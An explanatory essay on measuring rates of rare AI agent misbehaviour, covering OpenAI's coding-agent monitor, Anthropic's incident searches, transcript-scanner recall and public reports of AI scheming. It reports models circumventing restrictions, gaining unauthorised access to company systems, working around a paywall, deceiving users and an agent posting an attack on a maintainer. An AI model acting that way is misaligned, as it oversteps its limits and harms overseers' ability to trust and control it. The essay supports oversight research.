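An AI agent's log can contain hundreds of steps, so an event that is very rare per step may still occur in a noticeable share of tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, says automated monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (single outputs). If a task took 200 completions and the events were independent, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean that the model circumvented restrictions in about 2% of tasks. The summary reports clearly dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002% of completions,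 which on the same assumptions would affect at most about one task in 2,500.

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers. That is about 10 to 100 alerts per million runs, depending on the exact number of runs. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work was lower. To calculate that lower rate, the company would have to remove those tests from both the alerts and the runs.

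No real run triggered the highest severity level. If the monitor would have caught every such event, zero events in 10 million runs would give an upper bound of 0.3 per million by the rule of three. OpenAI's monitor flagged every incident that employees had separately reported, which is some evidence for that assumption, but employees probably report the most obvious incidents.

Anthropic's search for serious incidents resembles Waymo's tiers more closely. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems because of a misconfigured internet connection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them.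 The search found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic, and no others of similar or worse severity.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 0.008 per million, but most of those transcripts gave Claude little opportunity for an incident. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or 21 per million. The second rate is over 2,500 times the first, mainly because its denominator is more relevant. Neither rate measures incidents in customers' use of Claude.

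The earlier search missed the fourth incident because it left out a group of transcripts that also had internet access. A scanner with better recall would still have missed it. A self-driving car company would make the same mistake if it did not run its detector on some of its miles.

Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The developers also knew about these incidents when they designed the larger search. A random check of unflagged transcripts would need a very large sample to settle the matter. If reviewers read 10,000 of the 472 million and found no incidents, the scans could still have missed more than 140,000. Planting realistic examples and counting how many the scans catch would be more informative.

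Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious behaviour. In one category, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and presents them as examples. Engineers can use them to decide what to fix, but estimating a rate would also require the number of opportunities for each mistake, such as how many sensitive forms Claude encountered.

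### How well transcript scanners work

Most of these figures depend on how many events the scanning software catches. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured this by having people grade both flagged and unflagged transcripts. The transcripts came from standard tests of AI agents, and the scanners looked for flaws in the tests, such as an answer left where the agent could find it.

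They aimed to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test, then weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented. Recall is hard to estimate precisely this way. Suppose a scanner flags 40 transcripts and leaves 400 unflagged, and people grade 25 of each. Each graded flagged transcript then has a weight of 1.6 and each graded unflagged one a weight of 16. If 15 of the graded flags are correct, they represent 24 true flaws. Estimated recall is then 100% if the graders find no flaws among the unflagged transcripts, 60% if they find one and 43% if they find two.

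The actual intervals were wide for most of the flaws. The table shows the results for the scanner that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Flaw in the test | Transcripts scanned | Graded by people | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the agent | 1,081 | 333 | 70% (58% to 84%) |
| Unclear answer format | 895 | 163 | 25% (13% to 51%) |
| Answer easy to guess | 256 | 79 | 93% (80% to 100%) |
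| Broken tools | 895 | 167 | 74% (42% to 100%) |

If a scanner with the recall in the last row had found 30 true events, the best estimate of the total would be about 41, but any total from 30 to 71 would be consistent with the interval. Results also depended on the model, and recall for broken tools was only 17% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used instead of GPT-5.4.

Even these figures may be too favourable, because the graders could see the scanners' output and may have overlooked the same flaws the scanners did. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that long transcripts are hard to grade and that people may have missed some violations.

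They had wanted about 100 confirmed violations to measure recall reasonably well. Finding that many by random review takes about 1,000 transcripts if 10% of them have a flaw, but about a million messages if the event occurs in 0.01% of them. A company measuring rare harm in real conversations therefore has to sample likely cases more heavily, and its estimates will then have the same wide intervals unless it also grades many unflagged logs.

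### Why public posts give no rate

Researchers who can't search a company's logs can still collect what users publish. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases in which an AI system seemed to deceive its user or pursue a goal against instructions. They gathered 3.39 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. One language model narrowed these to 183,420, and a second scored those. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents.

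This resembles tiered review, except that its first step has no known sampling fraction. An incident enters the collection only if a user notices it, takes a screenshot and posts it on X with words that match the search. Nobody knows the chance of that, so nobody can calculate a weight. If users posted one incident in 100, the 698 would represent about 70,000 incidents. If they posted one in 10,000, the 698 would represent about 7 million. The collection also has no denominator for a rate, because the number of posts doesn't measure how many tasks the AI systems carried out. Jiang and Colditz make the same objection to incident reports in general.

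The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, which suggests that more posting alone doesn't explain the increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found the increase highly statistically significant, but their test accounts only for chance variation in the counts, not for growth in use or changes in what users choose to post. If people gave AI agents five times as much work over those months, the rate per task would not have risen at all.

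Public incidents can still show that a behaviour happens outside the laboratory. In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. A developer could also check how many of the incidents involving its own models its monitoring had already flagged. This would give a rough estimate of recall, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour that users notice.
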